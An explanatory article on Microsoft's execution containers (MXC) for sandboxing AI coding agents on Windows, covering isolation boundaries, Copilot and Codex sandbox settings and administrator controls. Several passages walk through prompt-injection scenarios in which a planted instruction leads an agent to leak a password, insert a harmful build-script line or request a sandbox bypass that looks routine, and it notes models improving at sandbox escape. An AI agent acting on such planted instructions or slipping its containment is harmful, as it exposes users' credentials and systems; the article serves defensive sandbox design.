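The overly permissive policies that Microsoft admitted to in the same warning are a separate problem. A permissive policy allows a program to open a folder, while a weak boundary lets the program open it even though the policy forbids it. Dana can catch a bad policy by reading it, but finding a flaw in the boundary requires knowing how to attack Windows.

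### From the preview warning to version 1.0

The warning was still in the repository in August. Microsoft removed it on 6 October, the day before version 1.0 came out, but didn't change any of the container types at the same time, according to the project notes titled *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. The notes therefore advise developers to keep treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not as a defence against a determined attacker. This is one developer's reading of the documentation and isn't based on tests.

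In its release post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft describes a "managed execution boundary". The container is designed to stop an agent from changing the server configuration, regardless of the model's output or the code it generates. This description is much more confident than the June warning. But the phrase doesn't come from Microsoft's servicing policy, and the company does not appear to have declared MXC itself a security boundary.

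### What the servicing policy covers

The 2024 version of Microsoft's servicing criteria is older than MXC and so doesn't mention it, but MXC relies on several of the boundaries that Microsoft lists there:

| Boundary | What should be impossible | Which container relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | An unauthorised process reads or changes another's code or data | All of them |
| AppContainer | A sandboxed process gets at code or data beyond what its capabilities allow | Process container |
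| User | One user gets at another's code or data without authorisation | Session container |
| Session | One sign-in session gets at another without authorisation | Session container |
| Virtual machine | An unauthorised Hyper-V guest gets at another machine's code or data | Containers that use a virtual machine |

The process boundary offers limited protection between programs run by the same user. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Security boundaries in Windows*, a process generally can't access another's data, even if the same user started both. However, Windows by default lets a user's ordinary programs open each other's memory, which is how a debugger works. An uncontained command running as Dana could therefore probably read data from her text editor while it is open. AppContainer prevents this because the second access check, against the container's identity, applies to processes as well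 as files.

Suppose a malicious install script reads Dana's SSH key from inside a process container. If a flaw in Windows let the script past the access check, the script broke the AppContainer boundary, and Microsoft should fix the flaw if it is severe enough. If MXC translated the policy wrongly and opened her whole profile, Windows correctly enforced the wrong rules. Microsoft would presumably fix that bug too, but the criteria don't make clear whether it counts as a broken boundary. If Dana listed the profile in the policy herself, Microsoft has nothing to fix.

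Administrator rights weaken all of these boundaries. ADMIN Magazine notes that Microsoft generally doesn't treat what a program does with administrator rights as a vulnerability, even if the program is malware. If Dana starts her coding agent from an administrator terminal and only its commands run in containers, the agent program itself could undo most of the protection.

### Session containers

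A session container takes over the separate account and session of the 2025 agent workspace.

The separate session protects Dana's desktop more simply than a process container does, because MXC doesn't have to block the clipboard, keystrokes and other shared features one by one. According to ADMIN Magazine, programs in one session also can't use network drives or printers connected in another. If Dana's PC maps her team's shared folder to a drive letter, the contained code won't find that drive.

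Microsoft designed session containers to last longer than a single command. A developer controls them through five steps:

1. Provision: MXC prepares the container.
2. Start: the container begins running.
3. Exec: the agent program runs a command in it, and can repeat this step.
4. Stop: the container shuts down.
5. Deprovision: MXC removes it.

This suits the testing part of the standard task. The agent can start a local copy of the website with one command, leave it running, and test it with other commands. When Dana is finished, the agent program stops and removes the container, but the changes to the repository stay. Removing the container presumably also deletes the temporary account and its profile, although the 2025 preview sometimes left such profiles behind.

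In June, Microsoft announced that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, with more to follow. These sessions have no desktop to click on, so an agent like Copilot Actions couldn't work in one, and Dana couldn't watch it or take over the mouse. A coding agent loses little, because even its browser tests can run there in the "headless" mode of common browsers, which works without a screen.

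For programs without a graphical interface, session containers add a documented way to run terminal commands, which the workspace never had. The preview SDK provided the function `execInSandboxAsync` for this. This difference largely answers the objection that Microsoft already had the right mechanism for coding agents in 2025 and only needed to give them access.

As in the workspace, the separate account lets administrators distinguish the agent's actions from Dana's. Windows gives the agent either a local identity or one from Entra.

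But Dana would again face many of the problems of a second account, including build tools that the account can't read and Git's ownership check. Microsoft says access policies can apply to sessions and gives file rules as an example. In its June description, it mentions network limits only for process isolation, so a developer should check that a session container can block connections before relying on one to do so.

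It is not clear whether session containers are ready for ordinary use. In August they were experimental and required Windows Insider build 26300.8553 or later (*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*). CodeReport Global, summarising Microsoft's overview after the October release, lists them beside WSL containers and "microVM backends as experimental", where "experimental" could describe only the microVM backends or the others as well. In November, Microsoft included session containers on its developer page without a warning. MXC as a whole is generally available, but its SDK can include experimental options, so session containers may still be one of them.

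### Which containers use a hypervisor

Some of the trade press made MXC sound stronger than it is. SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents*, a summary of Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check*, calls MXC a "hypervisor-backed isolation layer". A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and uses features of the processor to keep them apart. The repository shows that the default container on Windows doesn't use one for isolation:

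| Container on Windows | Separate virtual machine? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Process container (default) | No | Released |
| Session container | No | Experimental in August 2026, unclear since |
| Windows Sandbox | Yes | Experimental in August 2026, unclear since |
| WSL container | Yes, the one that runs Linux | Experimental within MXC in August 2026, unclear since |
| Micro-virtual machine | Yes | Experimental |

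The defaults on Linux and macOS, Bubblewrap and Seatbelt, don't use a hypervisor either. Millward reported in October that GitHub Copilot could use MXC without a separate virtual machine and that Microsoft planned to offer one as an option later.

The error matters because process and session containers share the Windows kernel with everything else on the PC, so a serious kernel flaw could let code escape from either of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor or the devices and folders that the host shares with it.

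Microsoft writes in its container security documentation that neither Linux containers nor Windows Server containers are a robust security boundary, and it strongly recommends hypervisor isolation where customers who may attack each other share a machine. This assessment doesn't apply directly to MXC's process container, which works differently from Windows Server containers, but the shared kernel is a weakness in both.

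Stronger isolation usually adds more overhead. In its guidance on deploying agents, Anthropic rates the isolation of a lightweight sandbox as "good" with very low overhead, and that of virtual machines as "excellent" with high overhead. The higher rating holds only if the virtual machine is set up correctly. If Dana shares her whole profile with a virtual machine, code inside it can read her SSH keys without attacking the hypervisor.

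### Micro-virtual machines, WSL containers and Cloud PCs

Micro-virtual machines are meant to give a hypervisor's protection with less overhead. Microsoft added them because language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. A micro-virtual machine shares the PC's processor and hypervisor but not the Windows kernel. MXC has two kinds, Nanvix and Hyperlight, both still experimental in October. According to the project notes, the Nanvix documentation lists about 100 milliseconds from launch to the first guest code and about 100 MB of memory. Hyperlight starts from a saved snapshot and runs a unikernel, a program packaged with only the parts of an operating system it needs. It supports languages such as Python and JavaScript (through Node.js). Micro-virtual machines could work well for a short script the model has just written. They look much less suitable for a website build, which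 starts shells, Git and install scripts, and neither kind is a copy of Windows that could run Dana's existing tools.

WSL, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, runs Linux programs in a virtual machine on the PC. Microsoft made WSL containers generally available in late September 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *WSL containers are generally available on Windows*). MXC's own support for them was separate and still experimental in August. A WSL container shares the virtual machine's Linux kernel and can access any Windows folders the user makes available. The virtual machine uses memory, although ITdaily's *Microsoft ships Linux containers to Windows* describes changes that return unused memory to Windows more reliably. Linux traffic goes through Windows, so the same network security rules can apply to it. Opening Windows files from Linux has long been slow, but Microsoft says a new file system doubles the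 speed (TechRadar's *Microsoft just made a huge Linux move*).

Dana could build her website this way, since npm works on Linux, but she would need Linux versions of her tools. Some packages also install different files on each system, so if the agent runs `npm install` in Linux and she then starts the site from Windows, the site may fail until she reinstalls the packages.

With Windows 365 for Agents, the agent's Cloud PC doesn't share a kernel or disk with Dana's machine. It can't read her `web.config` unless someone sends it a copy, which makes her consider whether the agent needs the file. Microsoft says an attack would affect only a disposable cloud machine. The company described the service as generally available in June 2026, but listed its integration with MXC as future work. An organisation has to pay for and manage Cloud PCs, and the agent needs its own copy of the repository and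 tools, which is a lot of setup for a small change to a website.

### Flaws and independent tests

There seems to be no published independent security test of MXC, and no confirmed escape from one of its containers. This absence is weak evidence of safety, because version 1.0 came out only in October 2026 and researchers may not have published their work yet. CodeReport Global warns that Microsoft's descriptions are product claims and that general availability is not a security certification.

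*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* summarises a 9 October discussion on the developer forum Hacker News, which is the closest thing to an outside review. One participant claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but posted no evidence when asked. Another had almost no confidence in the code because the documentation read as if a language model had written it with instructions to make everything work no matter what. A third counted about 350,000 lines of code, a large amount to check, but someone replied that the counting tool had misread comments and that at least half of the total was comments or tests.

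These remarks suggest where a careful tester might look, but none of them shows a flaw. AppContainer dates from Windows 8, so attackers and defenders have had many years to study it. The code that turns an MXC policy into Windows settings is new, and a mistake there could expose a folder even if AppContainer works perfectly.

InfoQ (2026) noted in June that developers on Linux could already choose hardware-backed options such as Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine. Anyone who must run hostile code today may prefer these, at least until outsiders have tested MXC. For an agent whose errors are mostly accidental, the process container is already a large improvement over running every command with Dana's full rights.

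### What a working container leaves open

A container can enforce its policy perfectly and still let data out. Suppose the website sends crash reports to an online monitoring service, and Dana allows connections to that service so the tests can run. A malicious package reads `web.config`, as the policy permits, and sends the contents to the attacker's own account with the same service. The proxy allows the connection because the service is on its allowlist.

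An attacker may not need the network. If `web.config` contains a database password, a prompt-injected agent could copy it into a script on the home page. The policy allows access to every file the agent touches, and nothing leaves the container until Dana publishes the site. Anyone who views the page's source can then read the password.

Code written inside the container can also do damage later, when another machine runs it. Many teams have a build server that downloads each new version of a repository, runs its build script and deploys the result. Suppose the agent follows a planted instruction and adds a line to that script to change the production settings. Inside the container, the line fails because the agent can't write to `web.config` and has no deployment key. The build server has the key, so once Dana submits the change, the server runs the line and breaks the live site.

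A stronger boundary wouldn't prevent this. Even if the agent had worked in a micro-virtual machine or on a Cloud PC, the harmful line would have come back with the rest of its work, because the task is to return changed code. Someone has to review the changes before they run elsewhere, and check build scripts more carefully than the text of the home page. The team can also require a second person's approval before the server deploys anything.

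The third gap concerns the agent's rights on other people's machines. Suppose Dana has connected her agent to the company that hosts her website, through a remote MCP server with a tool for changing the site's settings. When the agent calls the tool, the hosting company makes the change because the request carries Dana's sign-in. The local copy of `web.config` stays unchanged. If only shell commands run in the container, the request doesn't pass through it. If the whole agent runs there, the container lets the request through as an ordinary connection to an allowed address.

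Only the hosting company can refuse such a request, so it has to limit the agent through the permissions it grants. Writing about Azure SRE Agent, Jaloza says that standing credentials, which stay valid from one task to the next, let an agent work without waiting for a person but increase the risk, while human review makes the agent safer but less independent. For a shared agent of this kind, Microsoft also asks who is making a request, what authority they have and where the credentials are while the agent runs.

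For the standard task, Dana could give her agent a token that expires after an hour and can read the deployment settings but not change them. The agent program can keep the token outside the container, where an install script can't read it. If her hosting company offers only tokens with full control, she would do better to leave the agent disconnected and deploy the site herself.

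## Which coding agents use the containers, and who sets the rules

An agent's maker has to build MXC into it, so Dana's protection depends on which agent she uses and how its maker has set it up. GitHub Copilot CLI has used MXC since June 2026. Its sandbox became generally available on the same day as MXC 1.0, but Dana has to turn it on.

### Turning on Copilot's sandbox

A user turns on Copilot's local sandbox by typing `/sandbox enable` in a session. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, the sandbox starts immediately and stays on in later sessions until the user turns it off. Other sessions that are already open run without it until the user restarts them or enters the command there too. The user can also start a single sandboxed session with `copilot --sandbox` and check whether the sandbox is active with `/sandbox status`.

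Until the sandbox is on, Copilot's commands run with all of Dana's rights. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* describes the sandbox as "turned off by default" in the Copilot app, which is a separate program from the CLI and has its own settings. The sandbox is evidently off by default in the CLI too, since a developer has to enable it unless an employer requires it.

MXC runs on Windows 11 version 24H2, but Copilot's sandbox requires version 25H2 or 26H1 with recent updates. GitHub specifies the "BaseContainer tier", which appears to be the strongest of the three methods Holmwood found, so Copilot should not need to edit the ACLs on Dana's files. If Windows can't block a path she has denied, the command fails with an explanation instead of running with weaker protection.

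### What Copilot can open by default

Suppose Dana starts Copilot in the website's repository and changes none of the settings. The default policy fits the standard task fairly well:

| What | Access by default |
|---|---|
| Repository | Read and write, including `.git` |
| Build tools in her profile | Probably read, as developer tools |
| npm registry | Yes, along with the rest of the internet |
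| `web.config` | None until she adds it |
| SSH keys | None |

Much of this depends on the "Allow dev tool access" setting, which is on by default. It lets commands read the settings and caches of common developer tools and write to shared build caches, so Dana doesn't have to find and list every folder that npm uses. That was the hardest part of writing a policy by hand. She can enter `/sandbox policy npm install` to see which paths that command would be allowed to access, without running it.

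The setting is convenient, but according to GitHub it also exposes package managers' settings, including "the tokens they store". These can include the publishing token in Dana's `.npmrc` file. Because the default policy also allows outgoing connections, a malicious install script could send the token to an attacker, who could then publish a harmful version of her package.

Write access to `.git` lets Copilot commit changes, but it also lets Copilot alter the hook scripts that Git later runs with Dana's full rights. She can deny access to `.git\hooks` and still let Copilot use Git.

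She also has to be careful where she starts the agent. Copilot's commands can change anything in the current folder and its subfolders, and a new terminal on Windows usually opens in the user's profile folder. If she started Copilot there, its commands could change everything in her profile, including her SSH keys.

### Git credentials and website rules

GitHub handles sign-ins for Git and its command-line tool, `gh`, more carefully than npm tokens. A contained command receives a placeholder instead of the real credential. When the command connects to an approved address, a proxy outside the container replaces the placeholder with the real one. A malicious script that sends the placeholder elsewhere gives the attacker nothing useful. Dana can protect other credentials the same way if her tools read them from environment variables and send them in the header of a secure web request.

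This prevents theft, but a script can still use the credential through the proxy, for example to push a harmful change to the website's repository. GitHub limits Git credentials to their original server and repository path, which keeps the script away from Dana's other projects.

On Windows, the placeholders that help protect Dana's credentials work only if she turns on "Allow local network", which is off by default in the CLI. That setting also lets commands connect to other machines on her private network, such as a colleague's test server.

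Dana can also write rules for particular websites, using names such as `registry.npmjs.org`. These rules work by sending traffic through the same kind of local proxy. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox forces every connection through the proxy, but GitHub warns that on Windows, programs that ignore the proxy settings can connect directly and get around the rules. An ordinary npm download would follow Dana's rules, but a malicious script could ignore them. This is weaker than what MXC 1.0 makes possible, since Windows can block connections that bypass a proxy. For now, Dana's strictest option in Copilot is to turn off all outgoing connections once npm has downloaded the packages.

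### When the sandbox blocks a command

Suppose Dana adds `web.config` to the policy as a read-only file, and the agent tries to change it. Windows blocks the change and the command fails. If the sandbox is the likely cause, Copilot can ask Dana to approve another attempt with broader access. She can approve it, leave the command blocked, or turn off the sandbox for the rest of the session.

On supported versions of Windows, an approved retry first lifts the limits on files and processes but keeps those on the network. If the command still fails, Copilot can run it without a sandbox under the same approval. The command then runs as Dana, with her real environment variables and without the proxy. It gains no administrator rights, but it doesn't need them to change `web.config`, so a single approval from Dana could allow the change that Microsoft's October example was supposed to prevent.

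This prompt is reasonable in that it appears only after the sandbox has blocked something, so Dana should see far fewer prompts than if she had to approve every command. It also describes the command and the proposed retry. But the model chose the command, and a planted instruction can lead it to make a request that looks like a routine repair. After several harmless requests caused by a missing path, Dana may approve the next one without reading it.

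The "Allow sandbox bypass" setting, which controls the prompt, is on by default. When it is off, a blocked command stays blocked unless Dana changes the policy herself. That takes longer, but it lets her open one folder without giving the command all her rights. `/add-dir` opens a folder for the current session only.

### From shell commands to MCP servers

Early descriptions of Copilot's sandbox are out of date. In June, GitHub (2026) described a public preview that focused on shell commands. An MCP server that Copilot started could therefore still run with Dana's full rights, and so could a language server, which analyses code in the background, for example to find a function's definition.

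By the October release, GitHub (2026) had extended the sandbox to local MCP servers and language servers "where supported". The settings for both are now on by default in the CLI once the sandbox is on. For Dana, this closes the gap the 2025 architecture left for MCP servers started from an agent's own configuration file.

Some of Copilot's work runs outside the sandbox. GitHub writes only that "most of the commands and tools" run inside it. Copilot makes some web requests from the agent program itself, and these are subject to Copilot's network settings but not to the operating-system container. A remote MCP server runs on someone else's machine, and the placeholders don't protect the sign-in for it.

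The same sandbox is available in the Copilot app and in some sessions of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, the editor's sandbox similarly covers shell commands and their child processes, and in some cases MCP and language servers. The settings don't carry over, so a user who tightens the policy in the CLI has to tighten it again in the app, which allows local network access by default.

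### Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI

Two days after the October release, Millward correctly reported that Codex supported MXC. But Codex already had its own sandbox and MXC was only an option, so someone who installed Codex and started using it would not necessarily be using MXC.

OpenAI applies Codex's sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. On Windows, the preferred version is Wiesen's design, which uses separate accounts. If a company blocks its setup, Codex can use a weaker version that runs commands under the user's own account with a restricted token. That version still limits writes, but OpenAI warns that its network isolation is weaker because it has no firewall rule for a separate offline account.

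OpenAI's programmers added MXC to the Codex source code in September 2026. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a page that tracks one programmer's work, reproduces their descriptions of the changes. From 17 September, Codex accepted this setting in its configuration file:

```toml
[windows]
sandbox = "mxc"
```

With this setting, Codex won't switch to another sandbox if MXC is unavailable. Five days later, OpenAI added `prefer_mxc`, which uses MXC where it can and otherwise keeps the existing sandbox. That option is off by default. Unless OpenAI has changed this since, Dana would get OpenAI's own sandbox when she installs Codex.

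She might want to keep it that way for now. According to one of the September changes, programs in an MXC container with access to the local machine can both start local servers and connect to existing ones, and Codex can't allow only one of these. A contained command might then reach a test database on her PC that accepts connections without a password. But MXC can keep commands from reading most of her profile, while Codex's sandbox allows reads almost anywhere by default.

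Millward lists Anthropic's Claude Code among agents with "upcoming support", so it did not use MXC at the October release. Anthropic had introduced a sandbox for Claude Code a year earlier, built on the sandboxes that come with macOS and Linux. Windows developers could use it by running Claude Code inside WSL. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since released a version of the sandbox that runs directly on Windows.

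Google's Gemini CLI appears in neither of Millward's lists. In 2025 Google offered an optional sandbox that ran the agent in a Docker or Podman container, which could also work on Windows. Google seems to have made no public commitment to use MXC.

| Agent | MXC on Windows | Its own sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Preview on 2 June 2026, general release on 7 October; off by default | Uses MXC |
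| OpenAI Codex | Optional in the code since September 2026 | Separate accounts or a restricted token; on by default |
| Claude Code | Planned as of October 2026 | Optional since October 2025; on Windows, through WSL |
| Gemini CLI | Not on Microsoft's October lists | Optional container in Docker or Podman |
| OpenClaw | In use since June 2026 | Not needed for the parts that run in MXC |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Announced in June 2026, listed as supported in October | Built on MXC |

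Partners' statements are a poor guide to what a product does. When Microsoft announced the MXC preview in June, it published praise from several companies alongside its news about Copilot. Wiesen wrote that the work "allows us to explore new patterns", and the code for Codex followed about three months later. Tao Zhang, product chief at Manus, which also makes AI agents, described how MXC would let agents operate safely in companies. Four months later, support for Manus was still upcoming.

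A developer can sometimes contain an agent without waiting for its vendor. Varlock's configuration for the preview put all of Claude Code in a process container without any change by Anthropic. But Dana would then have to update the policy herself whenever a new version of the agent needed another folder.

### OpenClaw and OpenShell

OpenClaw is an agent that can keep running on a PC after its user walks away. Since June, it has used MXC on Windows to contain its gateway, which handles incoming messages, and its node, which acts on the PC. NVIDIA's OpenShell is a package for running other always-on agents in containers. Nous Research, which makes one such agent, Hermes, planned in June to use OpenShell and MXC together. In October, Millward still listed Hermes as upcoming.

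These agents need a different kind of policy from Dana's. If Copilot can't open a file while she is at her desk, she can decide whether to allow it. If OpenClaw needs a file at three in the morning, it has to wait unless the policy already allows access, which tempts people to allow too much in advance. An always-on agent also reads messages from strangers for weeks, which gives attackers many more chances to plant an instruction. A session container is better suited to such long-running work.

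### What administrators can control

A company can make some of these decisions for Dana. For Copilot, it can use GitHub's managed settings, which work without Intune. *GitHub Copilot Managed Settings*, one user's notes on the feature, describes several ways to deliver the settings, including a file in a private repository that every copy of Copilot downloads at sign-in and checks again each hour.

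For most settings, the company's value replaces the user's. For the sandbox, Copilot instead combines the restrictions from all sources, so Dana can add limits but can't remove those set by her company. If the company allows connections only to its own servers and the npm registry, she could block the registry but couldn't allow another site.

GitHub explains that even if a company requires the sandbox, Dana can turn it off for the rest of a session unless an administrator also sets `sandbox.allowBypass` to `false`. A third setting, `failIfUnavailable`, stops Copilot from working on a PC that can't enforce the sandbox. Without it, a company's oldest PCs might be the least protected.

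GitHub's settings affect only Copilot. Microsoft's controls in Intune are meant for more agents. In November, Microsoft (2026) began rolling out Intune policies that set file and network limits for MXC containers. The policies apply to "supported agents", which Microsoft did not name. Millward had reported in October that the policies would manage the process containers of agents that already use MXC, so a company can't use them to contain an agent that runs its commands outside MXC, as Gemini CLI apparently still does.

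Codex is a harder case because it can use either MXC or its own sandbox. An Intune policy for MXC presumably doesn't affect commands that run in OpenAI's sandbox. OpenAI has a separate setting that lets a company choose which Codex sandboxes employees may use, but according to the September changes that Navigara reproduces, this setting covers only the two older sandboxes and doesn't restrict MXC.

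Microsoft offers a cruder measure for agents that a company has not approved. An administrator can list unwanted programs in Intune's software compliance policy, which was in public preview in November. If Intune finds one on a Windows PC, it marks the PC as noncompliant. The company can then use Conditional Access, Microsoft's system for checking devices and sign-ins, to block that PC from company email, files and other services until the employee removes the program.

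This doesn't contain the agent, which can still run on the PC and read Dana's SSH keys. If those keys work on a server outside Conditional Access, an attacker can use them there. The rule may also miss many coding agents. Microsoft's example policy identifies programs by their MSI product codes, which come from a traditional type of Windows installer. A coding agent installed through npm has no such code.

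Microsoft's other tools help companies see who did what. Agent 365, its service for keeping track of a company's agents, combines what Defender, Entra and Intune detect. In May 2026 Microsoft began by detecting OpenClaw on Windows PCs and promised to add Copilot CLI and Claude Code "soon". Detection is useful even without containment, because a company can't write a policy for an agent it doesn't know about.

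Suppose a planted instruction makes Dana's agent download hundreds of customer records. If the agent works under her identity, the security team may have to block her account while it investigates. *Windows要好好管AI了！微软正式发布MXC* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 快科技, explains that if the agent had its own Entra identity, the company could cut it off and let its user keep working. Neither monitoring nor a container provides this. In October, though, Microsoft was still developing separate identities for agents on Windows.

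### A developer without an administrator

If Dana works for herself, she can use the same containers, but she has nobody to configure them for her. GitHub includes the sandbox in Copilot at no extra cost, and MXC is open source. Microsoft says Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, also offers home users protection against prompt injection. Defender may catch a known attack, but if it misses one, it doesn't limit what the agent can do.

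For the standard task, Dana would do well to change several of Copilot's defaults:

| Setting in Copilot CLI | Default | Better for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On |
| Allow sandbox bypass | On | Off |
| `web.config` | No access | Read-only |
| `.git\hooks` | Read and write | Denied |
| Outgoing connections | On | On for the download, then off |

She should also sign out of npm before the agent starts. This removes her token from the PC, so a script can't steal it, and the public registry doesn't require a token for downloads.

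These changes take a few minutes, much less time than writing an MXC policy from scratch. Copilot keeps the settings in Dana's profile and ignores sandbox settings in a repository, so a project she downloads can't loosen them. But if she denies access to a file that doesn't exist yet, such as `.env`, Copilot creates a folder with that name, and a build that expects a file there may fail.

The larger problem is that the developer has to know which settings to change. GitHub's instructions explain each one clearly, but if she types `/sandbox enable` and sees the word "enabled", she has little reason to suspect that code in the container can still read her npm token and send it anywhere. The agent's commands also run under her own account, so there is no separate identity to show afterwards that the agent was responsible.

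### Who should write the policy

Microsoft's rule that an agent can't be its own security authority doesn't settle who sets the rules. Its October post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, calls for a boundary "defined by the developer or organization", and the developer may be the company that makes the agent. In that case, a model compromised by prompt injection can't change the policy, but the agent's maker can still choose a permissive one before the agent starts.

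There are good reasons to let the agent's maker set the rules. GitHub knows which folders Copilot's usual tools need, and it can correct the list for everyone when a new version of npm moves its cache. Dana's IT department would have to learn of the change from broken builds, perhaps in dozens of projects it has never seen. A policy that breaks builds can also leave people less safe than a loose one if they respond by turning off the sandbox, as the Codex user did a day before he lost his files.

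The argument against letting an agent's maker set the rules is that the maker benefits from convenience while the user bears most of the risk. A failed build makes Copilot look bad immediately, but a stolen token may go unnoticed for months, and nobody may ever connect it to the agent. Copilot's defaults fit this concern fairly well. GitHub had a practical reason for each, but together they leave the sandbox off, the internet open, the bypass available and some tokens readable. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the company that built the container also chose these defaults for its own agent.

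Codex is evidence that makers of coding agents sometimes choose restrictions over convenience. OpenAI turns on Codex's sandbox by default and blocks network access unless the user approves it, but it puts almost no restrictions on reading files. Makers seem more willing to restrict actions that would alarm users immediately, such as deleting files, than reading that users wouldn't notice.

An outside party can also set the wrong rules. For example, a cautious administrator might block every folder outside the repository, then open everyone's whole profile after complaints about npm. MXC has a learning mode that could help. 快科技 describes it as recording what a policy would have blocked without blocking it, so the administrator could correct the policy before enforcing it. But the agent would have more access during that trial, so the trial should run on a machine without valuable keys.

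The two views concern different parts of the policy, which makes them easier to reconcile. The maker knows the tools, so it can find the folders that a build needs. Whether an agent may read a publishing token, connect to any website or ask to leave the sandbox depends mostly on what losses the user or company can tolerate. GitHub's managed settings already allow this division, since the company sets the minimum restrictions and GitHub's list supplies the rest.

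A developer working alone has no one else to set that minimum. Microsoft could set one in Windows, for example by blocking agents' containers from accessing stored publishing tokens unless the user grants access to them by name. It does not appear to have announced such a minimum, so for now Dana has to rely on the maker's judgement or use her own.
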